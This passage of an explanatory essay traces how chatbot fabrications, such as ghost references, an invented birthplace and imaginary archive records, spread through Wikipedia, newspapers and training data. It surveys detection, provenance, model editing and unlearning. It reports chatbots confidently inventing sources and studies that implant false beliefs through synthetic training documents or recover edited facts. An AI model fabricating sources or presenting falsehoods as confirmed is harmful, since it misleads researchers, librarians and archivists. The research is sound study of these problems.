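There are good reasons for doing this. A Victorian handbook that survives only in print might have no other kind of entry, and Tay's own blog posts have such entries because scholars have cited them. But this also means that a real book nobody has digitized can look exactly like one that never existed.

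Tay examined one ghost reference with 43 citations. It was attributed to two real researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, who had written about similar subjects but not this paper. The reference could have started as a human mistake rather than a chatbot's, because some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. However, those papers came from poor-quality publications, so their dates may be wrong.

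Later authors may have found the entry on Google Scholar or copied the reference from one another, as authors often do. Tay mentions a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

Tay then asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It said the paper existed and gave a web page as proof, but the page came from another journal that had only cited the paper. This is citogenesis of a reference rather than a fact, and it goes one step further than most of the cases above because a model took copies of the reference as confirmation. The paid version sometimes got it right by finding a social media post from the supposed authors, who were alive to object, unlike the author of an 1871 handbook.

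Models also create their own ghost references. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references it gave, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

Accuracy rose with a work's citation count. It began to improve sharply at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. The model learned titles and first authors most easily, while journal names and page numbers needed many more repetitions. Works on local history rarely get 90 citations, so a model without search would probably do badly on them.

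Many of the invented references had real parts. In one, Niimi found authors from one genuine paper, the beginning of a title from another and a real journal. Someone who checked only whether the authors and the journal existed would have accepted it.

### Requests for records that don't exist

Invented references also reach librarians. El Louadi recounts that in May 2025, American libraries noticed a sharp increase in requests for books that didn't exist. Some readers had seen the titles on AI-generated reading lists printed in the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. These books are probably the closest real counterparts to the moss handbook, although a recent book is much easier to check than one from 1871.

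The problem is harder for archives such as that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which holds records on wars and prisoners that historians and families use to trace individuals. ICRC's *Important notice* warns that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions, and even research platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. heise online's *AI* describes the ICRC as the latest in a growing list of institutions to speak publicly about the problem.

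The notice also tells readers that failing to find a record doesn't mean the ICRC is withholding it. People have evidently drawn that conclusion, or the ICRC expects them to. Giuseppe Igolino's biographer used a shipwreck to explain a missing manuscript, but readers with a convincing catalogue number can come up with their own explanation, such as that the archive is hiding the record.

Many current models decline to answer some questions, so the ICRC overstates the problem when it says that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Asking for a list of sources may still encourage these models to invent some.

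Staff at the Library of Virginia told Vergano they estimate that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of these emails contain invented citations, so the figure doesn't measure how many requests are for nonexistent records. The staff also presumably can't identify every email that a chatbot wrote.

Sarah Falls, who runs the library's support for researchers, said it was much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A published book should appear in library catalogues, but a letter may survive only in a box with no detailed list of its contents. To show that a supposed letter from the schoolteacher doesn't exist, an archivist might have to read everything in a collection and would still have to consider whether somebody had misfiled it.

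The library plans to ask people to check their sources and say when a source came from AI. It also expects to limit the time its staff spend on verification. This is reasonable, but some of the people it turns away will have a garbled reference to a real document.

### Complete loops about a person

The table shows how much of the loop people have documented in the best-known cases that nobody set up as an experiment.

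| Claim | Did a model invent it? | Where it appeared | Did people cite or copy it? | Did another model repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amberlihisar | Probably | Wikipedia | Not as fact, as far as we know | None known |
| Burke's translation prize | Yes | Grokipedia | None known | None known |
| Savage's controversies | Yes | Grokipedia | None known | None known |
| Discredited claims about Evans | Probably not | Grokipedia | Unknown | ChatGPT |
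| Paper with 43 citations | Unknown | Reference lists | Yes | ChatGPT |

Nobody has yet documented a complete loop about a person. Evans's case comes closest, but the claims probably didn't start with a model. The ghost reference has more of the later links, but it concerns a paper. In both cases ChatGPT found the falsehood by searching, so neither is evidence of retraining. (Bixonimania went from a web page to chatbots and a medical journal, but it was a disease, and researchers had planted it.)

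This is only weak evidence that complete loops are rare, because the first link usually leaves no public trace. If the blogger deletes the conversation in which a chatbot mentioned the moss handbook, the error in the blog post will look like an ordinary human mistake. The last link is also hard to prove, because nobody can tell from one unremarkable sentence which page a model learned it from. We know about the false claims on Grokipedia mainly because Burke and Savage read their own entries, which the schoolteacher can't do.

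## Blocking fabrications and tracing where a claim came from

Suppose a reporter at a local weekly newspaper asks a chatbot about the schoolteacher, and it answers that she was born in Ludlow, England. The chatbot made this up. The reporter rewrites the answer in his own words, and the newspaper prints it on 2 June 2026 without giving a source. On 20 June, a Wikipedia editor adds Ludlow to an article about the schoolteacher and cites the newspaper.

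This error should be easier to deal with than the moss handbook, because one of her three documents contradicts it. In 1861, British census-takers asked people where they were born, and her return lists a village in another county. But the return is on a subscription genealogy site, and neither the reporter nor the editor looked there.

Some remedies are meant to keep such a claim out of the record, and others to preserve its provenance, which is the record of where a claim, document or dataset came from and how it changed.

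### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

English Wikipedia's editors adopted a fast-deletion rule for AI-generated articles in August 2025. One reason, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, was that people could now generate bogus articles faster than anyone could delete them. Editors normally discuss a deletion for a week, but heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that administrators can skip this step if a machine obviously wrote the text and nobody checked it.

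The evidence has to be fairly blatant. According to the Taiwanese site yam News (2026), it can be a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, odd technical markup, or references that don't exist or make no sense. Editors must first rule out innocent explanations such as typing errors and dead links. Neither a single bad reference nor a detector's score, however high, is enough.

In March 2026 Wikipedia editors extended their ban on AI text from new articles to existing ones. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and nearly all were in favor. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, people may still accept a model's refinements to their own writing if the model adds no content. Under the same guideline, style alone can't justify sanctions, because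 some people naturally write like a language model.

Once an editor has a history of adding AI text, others can remove that editor's contributions without reviewing each one. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows this if the editor is blocked or inactive or has agreed to a cleanup, or if other editors have reached a consensus about that editor. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of ones that are very likely AI-generated. Anyone can restore an edit if they first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it. If the editor was an article's only significant contributor, an administrator can delete the article after five days without an objection.

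This spares volunteers from having to disprove every sentence, which may be impossible with an obscure figure. But an article about the schoolteacher is far more likely than one about Einstein to have a single contributor and nobody watching it, so accurate details from her baptism register could disappear along with the invented ones.

The volunteers of WikiProject AI Cleanup, who exposed the fortress at Trabzon as fake, do much of this work. They look for suspicious phrases and open the cited sources. A tool called WikiBlame helps them find who added a passage, and they then go through that person's other edits.

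Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia has also used a feature called LLM Paste Check to warn people who paste in chatbot text. Text copied from a chatbot can carry hidden information about its source. The feature checks longer passages for this information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. If it finds any, it prompts the user to remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. It works only in Wikipedia's visual editor, and it can't detect chatbot text that has lost the hidden information.

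Some evidence suggests that early warnings work. Wiki Education projected from the trend that about 25% of its participants would add AI text to live articles in fall 2025. After it began emailing people whose practice exercises its detector had flagged, the figure was 5%. There was no comparison group, and some participants may have become better at disguising AI text. Still, the emails were worth sending unless most of the apparent effect was illusory.

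None of these measures would stop the Ludlow claim. The Wikipedia editor typed one sentence, based it on a newspaper and broke no rule.

### Checking the citation

Software can easily check whether a cited work exists by looking it up in library catalogs or publishers' databases. This would catch many ghost references, as long as the software didn't rely on an index like Google Scholar, which listed the nonexistent paper with 43 citations.

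About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 new articles that the detector had flagged. Only 7% of the articles cited invented sources, but more than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the claims. Checking that the sources exist would therefore have caught about 12 articles, while checking that they support the claims would have caught about 120. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

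One of the cleanup project's examples is an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. An AI-written passage in it cited real works in German and French that were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

Researchers at Meta built a tool called SIDE to automate this harder check. SIDE turns a Wikipedia sentence into a search query, finds passages in a large collection of web pages, and scores how well each passage and the existing reference support the sentence. Among the 10% of citations that SIDE rated worst, people preferred its suggestion to the existing reference about 70% of the time. However, the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* notes that Wikipedia users who tried SIDE were twice as likely to prefer neither reference as to prefer the one it suggested.

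SIDE dates from 2023, and current models should be much better at comparing a sentence with a source. But in mid-2026 Wiki Education was still looking for an automated check that would work across Wikipedia. Meanwhile, it asks participants with flagged text to quote the paragraph that supports each claim.

Software can check only the sources it can open, so reading them better won't solve the problem for obscure figures. Suppose somebody correctly names the schoolteacher's village and cites a 1904 parish history that nobody has digitized. An automated check would reject this true statement for lack of evidence and accept the false one about Ludlow because a free web page supports it. Similarly, the art historian Oliver Wunsch observes in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that chatbots choose free online material over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship.

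Editors can also judge a source by its publisher. Next, a French technology news outlet, keeps a list of French-language news sites that appear to be mostly AI-generated. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) reports that the list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 by November 2026. More than 30,000 Wikipedia references and footnotes lead to 2,187 of these sites, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Next's staff identify the sites by eye. The list seems accurate, since Wikipedia's volunteers found no false positives when they checked an earlier batch of just over 800 sites.

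A list like this is very useful against content farms, but it would never include the weekly paper that printed the Ludlow claim. The paper exists, has real reporters, and its article gives Ludlow as her birthplace, so the citation passes all three checks.

More elaborate grading might not help. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) proposes that software assess a source's date and credibility, how often others have cited it, whether its author is known, whether it is biased, and whether the information is still current. The local paper would do well on most of these criteria, but none of them covers where the reporter got the birthplace.

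### What audits of training data record

Developers who want to keep fabrications out of a model need to know what its training data contains. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal researchers, began publishing audits of public datasets in 2023. The first audit covered more than 1,800 text datasets and traced each one's creators, sources, license and reuse. On popular hosting sites, license information was missing for more than 70% of the datasets, and error rates were above 50%.

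A second large audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licenses, but over 80% of the material in the whole collection came from sources that restricted commercial use. Many datasets evidently lost their sources' original terms as people copied and combined the data.

These audits suggest that provenance survives copying badly, though they dealt mainly with law and consent and don't show how many false statements the datasets contain. If people often lose track of a license, which is a few words attached to a whole dataset, they are very unlikely to keep a record of who first wrote one sentence in one of its documents.

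Even a perfect audit of this kind could only identify the dataset. It could show that a model had learned from a web crawl of July 2026, and perhaps that the crawl included the weekly paper's site, but it wouldn't trace the claim from the paper to the chatbot.

### Matching an answer to its training text

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, looks for individual passages. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public.

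1. It finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that also occur, word for word, in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive of these, since a phrase like "in the middle of the" occurs everywhere.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the question and the answer as a whole.

This takes a few seconds, even though the data contains more than four trillion tokens. The system uses an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find a phrase, it opens the list in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 halvings narrow four trillion entries to one.

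A document can match the wording of an answer without supporting its claim. If an OLMo model had produced the Ludlow claim, "was born in Ludlow" would probably match several documents about other people. A careless user could take the highlighted words as support without opening the documents and finding that none of them mentioned the schoolteacher. The tool would also miss the page a model learned a claim from if that page worded the claim differently. OLMoTrace's developers caution that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer.

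The tool suits obscure figures well in one respect, because few documents mention them. If only three name the schoolteacher, a researcher can read them all. If none also mentions Ludlow, that would be fairly good evidence that the model made up her birthplace, at least if it hadn't searched the web. A statement about Einstein could match thousands of documents, and reading ten of them would reveal little about where the claim began.

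Most people use models whose developers keep the training data private. Shaier and colleagues wanted models to cite the supporting parts of their training data as they write. This would help, but they acknowledged that people tend to trust a cited statement without opening the source. In the schoolteacher's case, a future model might cite the weekly paper for Ludlow and be right about where it learned the claim.

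### AI-text filters and older collections

Developers could also run a detector over web pages before training and discard those that a model seems to have written. Suppose 10% of pages are AI-written, roughly what Pew found in July 2026, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly removing 1% of the human ones. Out of every 1,000 pages, the filter would remove 90 AI pages and nine human ones, reducing the AI share from 10% to about 1%.

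Actual error rates are harder to measure. Pangram, the detector Wiki Education uses, flagged nothing when researchers gave it student edits from 2015 up to the release of ChatGPT without giving it the dates. This suggests that it raises few false alarms on ordinary prose, but it wrongly flagged some newer bibliographies and outlines. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

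People also make mistakes when judging whether AI wrote an article. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models judged correctly about 90% of the time. The share of their flags that are correct depends on how common AI articles are. If 5% of 1,000 articles are AI-written and such a person is right 90% of the time about both kinds, they will flag 45 AI articles and 95 human ones, so about two-thirds of the flags will be wrong.

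Losing 30 of 3,000 human-written pages about a famous person makes no difference. If only three pages mention the schoolteacher, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate has about a 3% chance of removing at least one, and a filter with a 5% rate has a 14% chance. The risk may be even higher, because a transcribed parish register is a list of names and dates, the kind of text Pangram misclassified.

The filter would also keep the Ludlow article, since a person wrote it. Some developers mark their models' output with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect later. In a trial covering about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, users rated watermarked text as highly as unwatermarked text. But the watermark is lost when someone restates the text in their own words, as the reporter did.

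A simpler approach is to use text collected before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Wikipedia's editors treat edits from before that date as very unlikely to be AI-generated. Old copies of Wikipedia and the earlier crawls in Common Crawl are useful for the same reason, although they aren't perfectly clean, since GPT-3 dates from 2020. (People sometimes compare such collections to steel made before the first atomic bomb tests, which has less radioactive contamination and is therefore useful in sensitive instruments.)

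These collections are free of most AI fabrications, but they still contain human ones. Any copy of Wikipedia from 2013 to mid-2022 includes the story of Alan MacMasters and his toaster, without a hoax label. The collections also lack anything archivists have digitized since. That matters little for Einstein, whose life was thoroughly documented online by 2022. But the best evidence about the schoolteacher may be a letter that somebody scans in 2028, which a developer who trusted only the older text would never use.

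### Signatures and archived copies

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program records what it did, computes a short fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the file after signing, its fingerprint will differ from the signed one.

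Credentials are most common on images, video and audio, and they are easily lost. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a content credential to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real. A valid signature can also be misleading. That year a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates.

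We can infer almost nothing from a missing credential on old material. Cameras in the 1860s couldn't attach digital signatures to photographs, and a scan can carry a signature only from whoever scanned it. If a county archive signed its scan of the census return, we could be confident that the image came from the archive and that nobody had altered it since, which would be useful if fake scans of Victorian documents became common. We still couldn't tell from the signature whether the census-taker had written down the right village.

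The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine helps date web pages by saving copies and recording when it made each one. A copy proves that a page existed by that date, which makes it much more reliable than the date printed on the page. It can't prove that the page didn't exist earlier, because the archive may not have copied it sooner. Archived copies also outlast the originals. Pew found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer available ten years later.

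Historians in the coming decades may have fewer of these copies. Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that 241 news sites disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, partly because publishers feared that AI companies would take their articles from the archive. USA Today Co. owned 87% of those sites. Many of its papers are local, and local papers are the most likely to write about a village schoolteacher.

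Suppose the weekly paper blocks archiving and quietly deletes "Ludlow" from its article in July. The Wikipedia sentence now cites an article that doesn't support it. Without an archived copy, a later editor can't tell whether the paper changed its text or the first editor misread it. If other websites have already copied the birthplace, there may be no public evidence left that they got it from the paper.

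The archives also need to be trustworthy. English Wikipedia's editors decided in February 2026 to stop using archive.today, a popular alternative to the Wayback Machine, after finding that somebody had altered some of its saved pages.

Blocking affects training data as well. A 2024 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 web domains behind several large training collections. In about a year, websites that supplied 5% of the text in one collection, C4, had told AI crawlers to stay out. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%. Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, but content farms have little reason to, so developers who respect the restrictions may train their models on a larger share of worse pages.

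### What each tool would reveal about Ludlow

The table assumes that the weekly paper allows archiving and that a researcher has access to every tool.

| Tool | Result for the Ludlow claim |
|---|---|
| LLM Paste Check | No warning, because the editor typed the sentence |
| Citation checks | The article exists and supports the claim |
| List of AI-generated news sites | The paper isn't on it |
| AI-text detector | The article is probably human |
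| Content credential | The paper did publish the article |
| WikiBlame | An editor added Ludlow to Wikipedia on 20 June 2026 |
| Web archive | The paper gave Ludlow by early June; no earlier page does |
| Collection from before late 2022 | She appears, but never with Ludlow |
| OLMoTrace (if the model was an OLMo model) | No training document connects her with Ludlow |
| The reporter's chat history | The chatbot supplied the birthplace |

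The first five results seem to confirm the false claim, so anyone who stopped there would trust it more than before. The dates are more useful. They show that Wikipedia copied the paper, so the two count as one source, and that the claim seems to have begun in June 2026. Only the chat history records the claim's origin, and the reporter may have deleted it.

Nothing in the table proves that she wasn't born in Ludlow. The census return suggests that, and it isn't a provenance tool.

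### When knowing the origin is enough

The lack of any mention of Ludlow before 2026 is much weaker evidence that the claim was invented than it looks, because a real discovery about an obscure figure would also be missing from earlier sources. If the reporter had paid for the genealogy site, read the census return and printed the right village, searches of the web archive and the older collection would have found no online mention of that birthplace before June 2026 either.

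A birthplace's absence from the older collection is stronger evidence against it when the person is famous. As a rough example, suppose a new claim about a birthplace is equally likely to be true or false, and an invented birthplace is never in the older collection. For a famous person, the true birthplace might be missing from the collection one time in 1,000. If the claimed birthplace is missing, the probability that it is true falls from 50% to about 0.1%. For the schoolteacher, the true birthplace might be missing nine times in ten, so the probability falls only to 47%.

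People tracing a claim also tend to stop at the first respectable publisher they reach. For the Casio watch that was the BBC, and for Ludlow it would be the weekly paper.

Defenders of provenance tools reasonably reply that it is often enough for a reader to know that three apparent sources are one, even without knowing whether the claim is false. As the example with Bayes' rule showed, that alone can remove most of the apparent support. If the one remaining source turns out to be a chatbot's guess, the claim has no support, and Wikipedia's editors can remove it without proving anything about the schoolteacher's birth. Some models can also benefit, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it was given a note that several reports came from one wire story.

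This reply seems right to me for an encyclopedia, which has to decide what to print. It is less helpful to a biographer who wants to know where she was born. It also needs some care, because a claim from a chatbot isn't necessarily false. The model might have found a transcription of the census.

The reply depends on somebody being able to expose the shared origin, and in this example only the reporter could. If he had written that the birthplace came from a chatbot, the Wikipedia editor would have known not to use it. If he had found it in the census and said so, anyone with a subscription could have checked it.

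## Correcting an error that has already spread

The archivist disproved the claim with one document, the publisher's 1871 catalogue, which listed no moss handbook. Removing the claim requires quite different methods for the original page, the copies and the models.

### Deleting a false entry or labeling it

The blogger and Wikipedia's editors can each delete the sentence in a minute. If a whole person is invented, like Alan MacMasters, the supposed inventor of the toaster, editors can delete the entire article, and nobody can copy it from there again.

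Deleting a Wikipedia article hides its edit history from everyone except administrators, so other readers lose the dated evidence that the claim began there. Copies elsewhere stay up, and since no real source mentions an invented person, a search for the name then finds only those copies. Deletion thus reopens the data void that the hoax originally filled. An editor who finds the copies may restore the claim in good faith, much as the rabbit term "fluffle" came back with a newer citation.

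The alternative is a labeled record, a page under the same name that explains that the person never existed, how the claim began and who repeated it. The archival directory entry for the author Augustus Buell similarly describes his biographies as mostly fabricated. Printed works can also be labeled, as Gale could have done by putting Barnhart's list of invented botanists at the front of its 1968 reprint.

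Several chatbots corrected their answers about bixonimania once news stories and a Wikipedia article explained the hoax, which is some evidence that this works. But the hot dog champion's BBC article debunking his own claim may have added to the claim's apparent support. The wording of the label probably matters. A warning only at the top can get separated from the false biography below it, as could happen with Wikipedia's copy of the Amberlihisar article. A record that repeats "the invented botanist Gustav Kehr" throughout is safer.

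A label can also be wrong. Two of the four botanists whom Barnhart left off his list turned out to be real. When the only evidence against a person's existence is a lack of sources, "no known source before 2026 mentions her" is a better label than "she never existed".

The schoolteacher's article can correct the claim about the moss handbook in one sentence, such as "Some websites credit her with an 1871 handbook, but the publisher's catalogue doesn't list it." This introduces the false claim to people who had never heard it, so quiet deletion would probably be better if the claim had reached only one little-read blog. Once other sites have copied it, readers will come across it anyway and need to be able to find the correction.

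### Reaching the copies

Nobody keeps a list of the copies, their owners don't have to respond, and printed books can't be edited. If ten sites carry the claim and each owner has an 80% chance of removing it when asked, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. Wikipedia's citations of retracted papers took years to correct, even with a public list to work from.

A published correction can help even if the owners do nothing, because a search may find it alongside the copies. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether publishing corrections changes chatbots' answers. From February 2026, its reporters took false claims they were about to debunk and wrote a neutral question about each, of the kind a reader might ask. They put the questions to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 just before publishing their articles and again afterwards.

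In the first five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. (One entry can cover several models.) For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real, then corrected themselves after the fact-check came out. In five of the six later entries, models repeated an earlier mistake. In the sixth, Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

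After Full Fact published its articles, it recorded no further errors for most of the claims that had produced them. Some of the new answers cited the articles, which is good evidence that the articles caused the change. Other answers may have changed by chance or because other outlets had debunked the same claim. Full Fact had no comparison group of claims it hadn't written about. It also didn't report how many questions it asked in total, so we can't calculate an error rate.

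OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a connection for software developers, which doesn't reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when retested. But Google retested them after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the results are weak evidence of what Gemini would have answered before.

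The archivist's correction would be on a much less prominent site than Full Fact's, but it would compete with far fewer pages, because a search for the schoolteacher returns only a handful.

### Retraining

Correcting the web pages doesn't change a model that has already learned the claim. One remedy is to train a new model from scratch on corrected data. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, call this the strongest guarantee but consider it infeasible for models in wide use. Developers train new models for other reasons, so the archivist could wait for the next one, but it will learn the claim about the handbook again if enough copies of the claim remain in its training data.

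Retraining is also likely to be better at removing the false claim than at teaching the correction. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) proposes that each appearance of a fact in training makes the model a little more likely to produce it, but that this effect fades as the model trains on other text. If the next appearance comes too late, the gains never build up. If this hypothesis is right, a single note on an archive's website would probably have little effect. The realistic goal is a model that has never learned about the handbook and declines to list the schoolteacher's books.

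### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes a small part of a trained model so that it gives a new answer to one question. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Grete Stern, spouse, Horacio Coppola". The best-known methods then take three steps.

1. They find the layers, or stages of the model's calculation, that matter most when it recalls facts.
2. They work out what those layers would have to produce, given the subject's name, for the model to answer with the new object.
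3. They change the numbers in those layers to produce it, while trying not to affect other subjects.

A developer could correct the schoolteacher's false birthplace by replacing Ludlow with the village in the census. The handbook is harder to correct because there is no true title to put in its place, so the developer would have to use something like "none known".

Researchers used to report that about 96% of edits succeeded. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited answers that Llama 2 had got wrong, then questioned the model as a user would. On average, only 38.5% of the edits worked, and the best of the six methods succeeded 61% of the time. Earlier tests had given the models help that no user could provide. The tester supplied the correct beginning of a multi-token answer before asking for the next token, and cut off the output at the length of the right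 answer. A model could therefore pass by naming Horacio Coppola even if it would have gone on to name another husband. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate fell to about 10%.

A successful edit may not last through fine-tuning, the further training that developers often give a model for a particular purpose. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and fine-tuning, and found that edits generally decayed, though by very different amounts. After 1,000 edits with a method called AlphaEdit, full fine-tuning on unrelated reasoning questions cut the success rate from 93% to 24% in Llama 2, but it stayed at 99% in GPT-J. These figures measure how often the new answer survived, not how often the old error returned.

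Wen and Zhang (2025) found in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that GPT-2 XL lost more of its edited facts during fine-tuning than of the facts it had learned in its original training. When the researchers left the first 40 of the model's 48 layers unchanged during fine-tuning, the edited facts lasted as well as the original ones. A developer fine-tuning an edited model could do the same, but only if they knew about the edits.

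The old answer also tends to remain in the model. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser and colleagues used 1,000 edited facts to develop a single input that, placed before a question, would bring back the model's original answer. When they tested it on 1,000 other edited facts, it worked 80% of the time. That input consisted of numbers that an ordinary user can't type, but a text version still worked 49% of the time. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) had already reversed edits by masking some of the edited numbers inside the model. This is a serious problem if somebody edited the model to hide private information. It matters less for the handbook, since hardly anybody would take such trouble to recover a false book title.

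### Related facts and unrelated ones

If a model is edited to say that a footballer has moved to another team, its answer about his coach should change, but its answer about his nationality shouldn't. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes how an edit can fail to update facts that depend on it, or disturb facts that don't. Similarly, a model that no longer lists the moss handbook should also stop calling the schoolteacher a botanical author, but it should still give the date of her baptism.

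Edits often fail to reach related facts. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that methods of this kind averaged below 50% on tests of related facts. An edit can fail even when the question is only reworded, as Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) found in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* They compared medical facts whose subject and object appeared together in fewer than ten papers with facts whose subject and object appeared together in at least 1,000.

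| Method and facts | Right answer to the edited question | Right answer when reworded | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rare facts | 98% | 68% | 84% |
| ROME, common facts | 99% | 73% | 84% |
| MEMIT, rare facts | 86% | 47% | 98% |
| MEMIT, common facts | 90% | 50% | 97% |

Rarity lowered editing scores by only a few percentage points, so a fact's obscurity isn't the main obstacle to editing it. The choice of method mattered more. ROME's edits carried over to reworded questions more often, but they also changed about one in six unrelated answers. Wen and Zhang found a similar side effect. GPT-2 XL could recall all of a set of 100 well-known facts before editing, but only about 80% of them after editing alone.

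Training on many documents works better than AlphaEdit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat 24 false statements as true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Changes made with AlphaEdit seldom carried over to related tasks. The researchers then had a model write 40,000 varied documents consistent with each false statement, and trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. After this training, Llama used the higher temperature even in indirect tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually stuck to plausible falsehoods when another model argued against them for several turns, but absurd ones were less stable.

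A developer could use the same technique to teach a true correction. But 40,000 documents about a woman who appears in three would have to contain a lot of invented detail, so correcting one fabrication could create many others. The result also suggests that models are unlikely to reject the handbook on their own, because plausible claims like it were the easiest to implant.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods train a model to stop producing certain information, so they don't need a replacement for the handbook. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step and makes the unwanted words less probable. Another trains the model to answer "I don't know". Developers usually train the model on other facts at the same time so that it doesn't lose those too.

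Rare facts seem to be easier to remove. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then used gradient ascent to make the models forget where people worked. In the smallest model, accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when given the start of a biography to continue, that model still supplied the employer considerably more often for people whose biographies had appeared more often in training. Rarer facts were also easier to remove from OLMo-7B, a larger model trained on real text, but the "rare" facts in that test included the capitals of countries, which are widely known.

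This is encouraging when a model has learned a claim from three web pages. However, the small models that learned to answer "I don't know" could still complete biographies with at least 98% accuracy. A model treated this way might decline to name the schoolteacher's books but still mention the moss handbook when asked for her life story.

Researchers often measure unlearning with a benchmark called TOFU. They teach a model about invented authors, try to make it forget some of them, and compare its answers with those of a model that never learned about the ones to be forgotten. The removal passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of answers. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) compared seven methods in English on three models, and only their own passed. Gradient ascent reduced the models' score for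 general usefulness to zero.

Even their method's results depended on the language of the question. After they removed facts from Llama 3 in English, the model passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. Anyone correcting a model would therefore have to check several languages as well as several wordings. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that further training on related material can also bring back supposedly forgotten facts.

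Nearly all these tests used small or old models, because the developers of leading models don't let outsiders change them. Newer methods may do better, but those developers would have to test them and report the results.

### Letting a retrieved page overrule the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and give it a correct page when somebody asks a question. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with editing the model, using about 500,000 changes to Wikidata, the database that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain. Editing methods that altered the model's weights broke down within the first few hundred updates. A system that stored the new facts and looked up the two closest matches for each question did far better, and still answered 79% of reworded questions correctly.

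It had trouble with questions that required two facts, such as which company made the device that podcasts are named after. The search found both facts only 10% of the time, because the question didn't mention the iPod. The archivist's correction could fail for the same reason. A chatbot might find the correction when asked about the schoolteacher by name, but when asked for Victorian women who wrote about mosses, it might add her from what it learned in training without searching for her.

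A model that finds the page may still keep its old answer. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) tested 1,000 questions where the supplied text contradicted the model's own answer. Ordinary retrieval resolved 8.4% of these conflicts, and the paper's proposed system resolved 54.2%. Other studies have found that models follow a page much more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to the quality of the evidence. In one study, researchers only swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their original answer 47% of the time. In another, the contradicting text was fluent and coherent, and models followed it 96% of the time.

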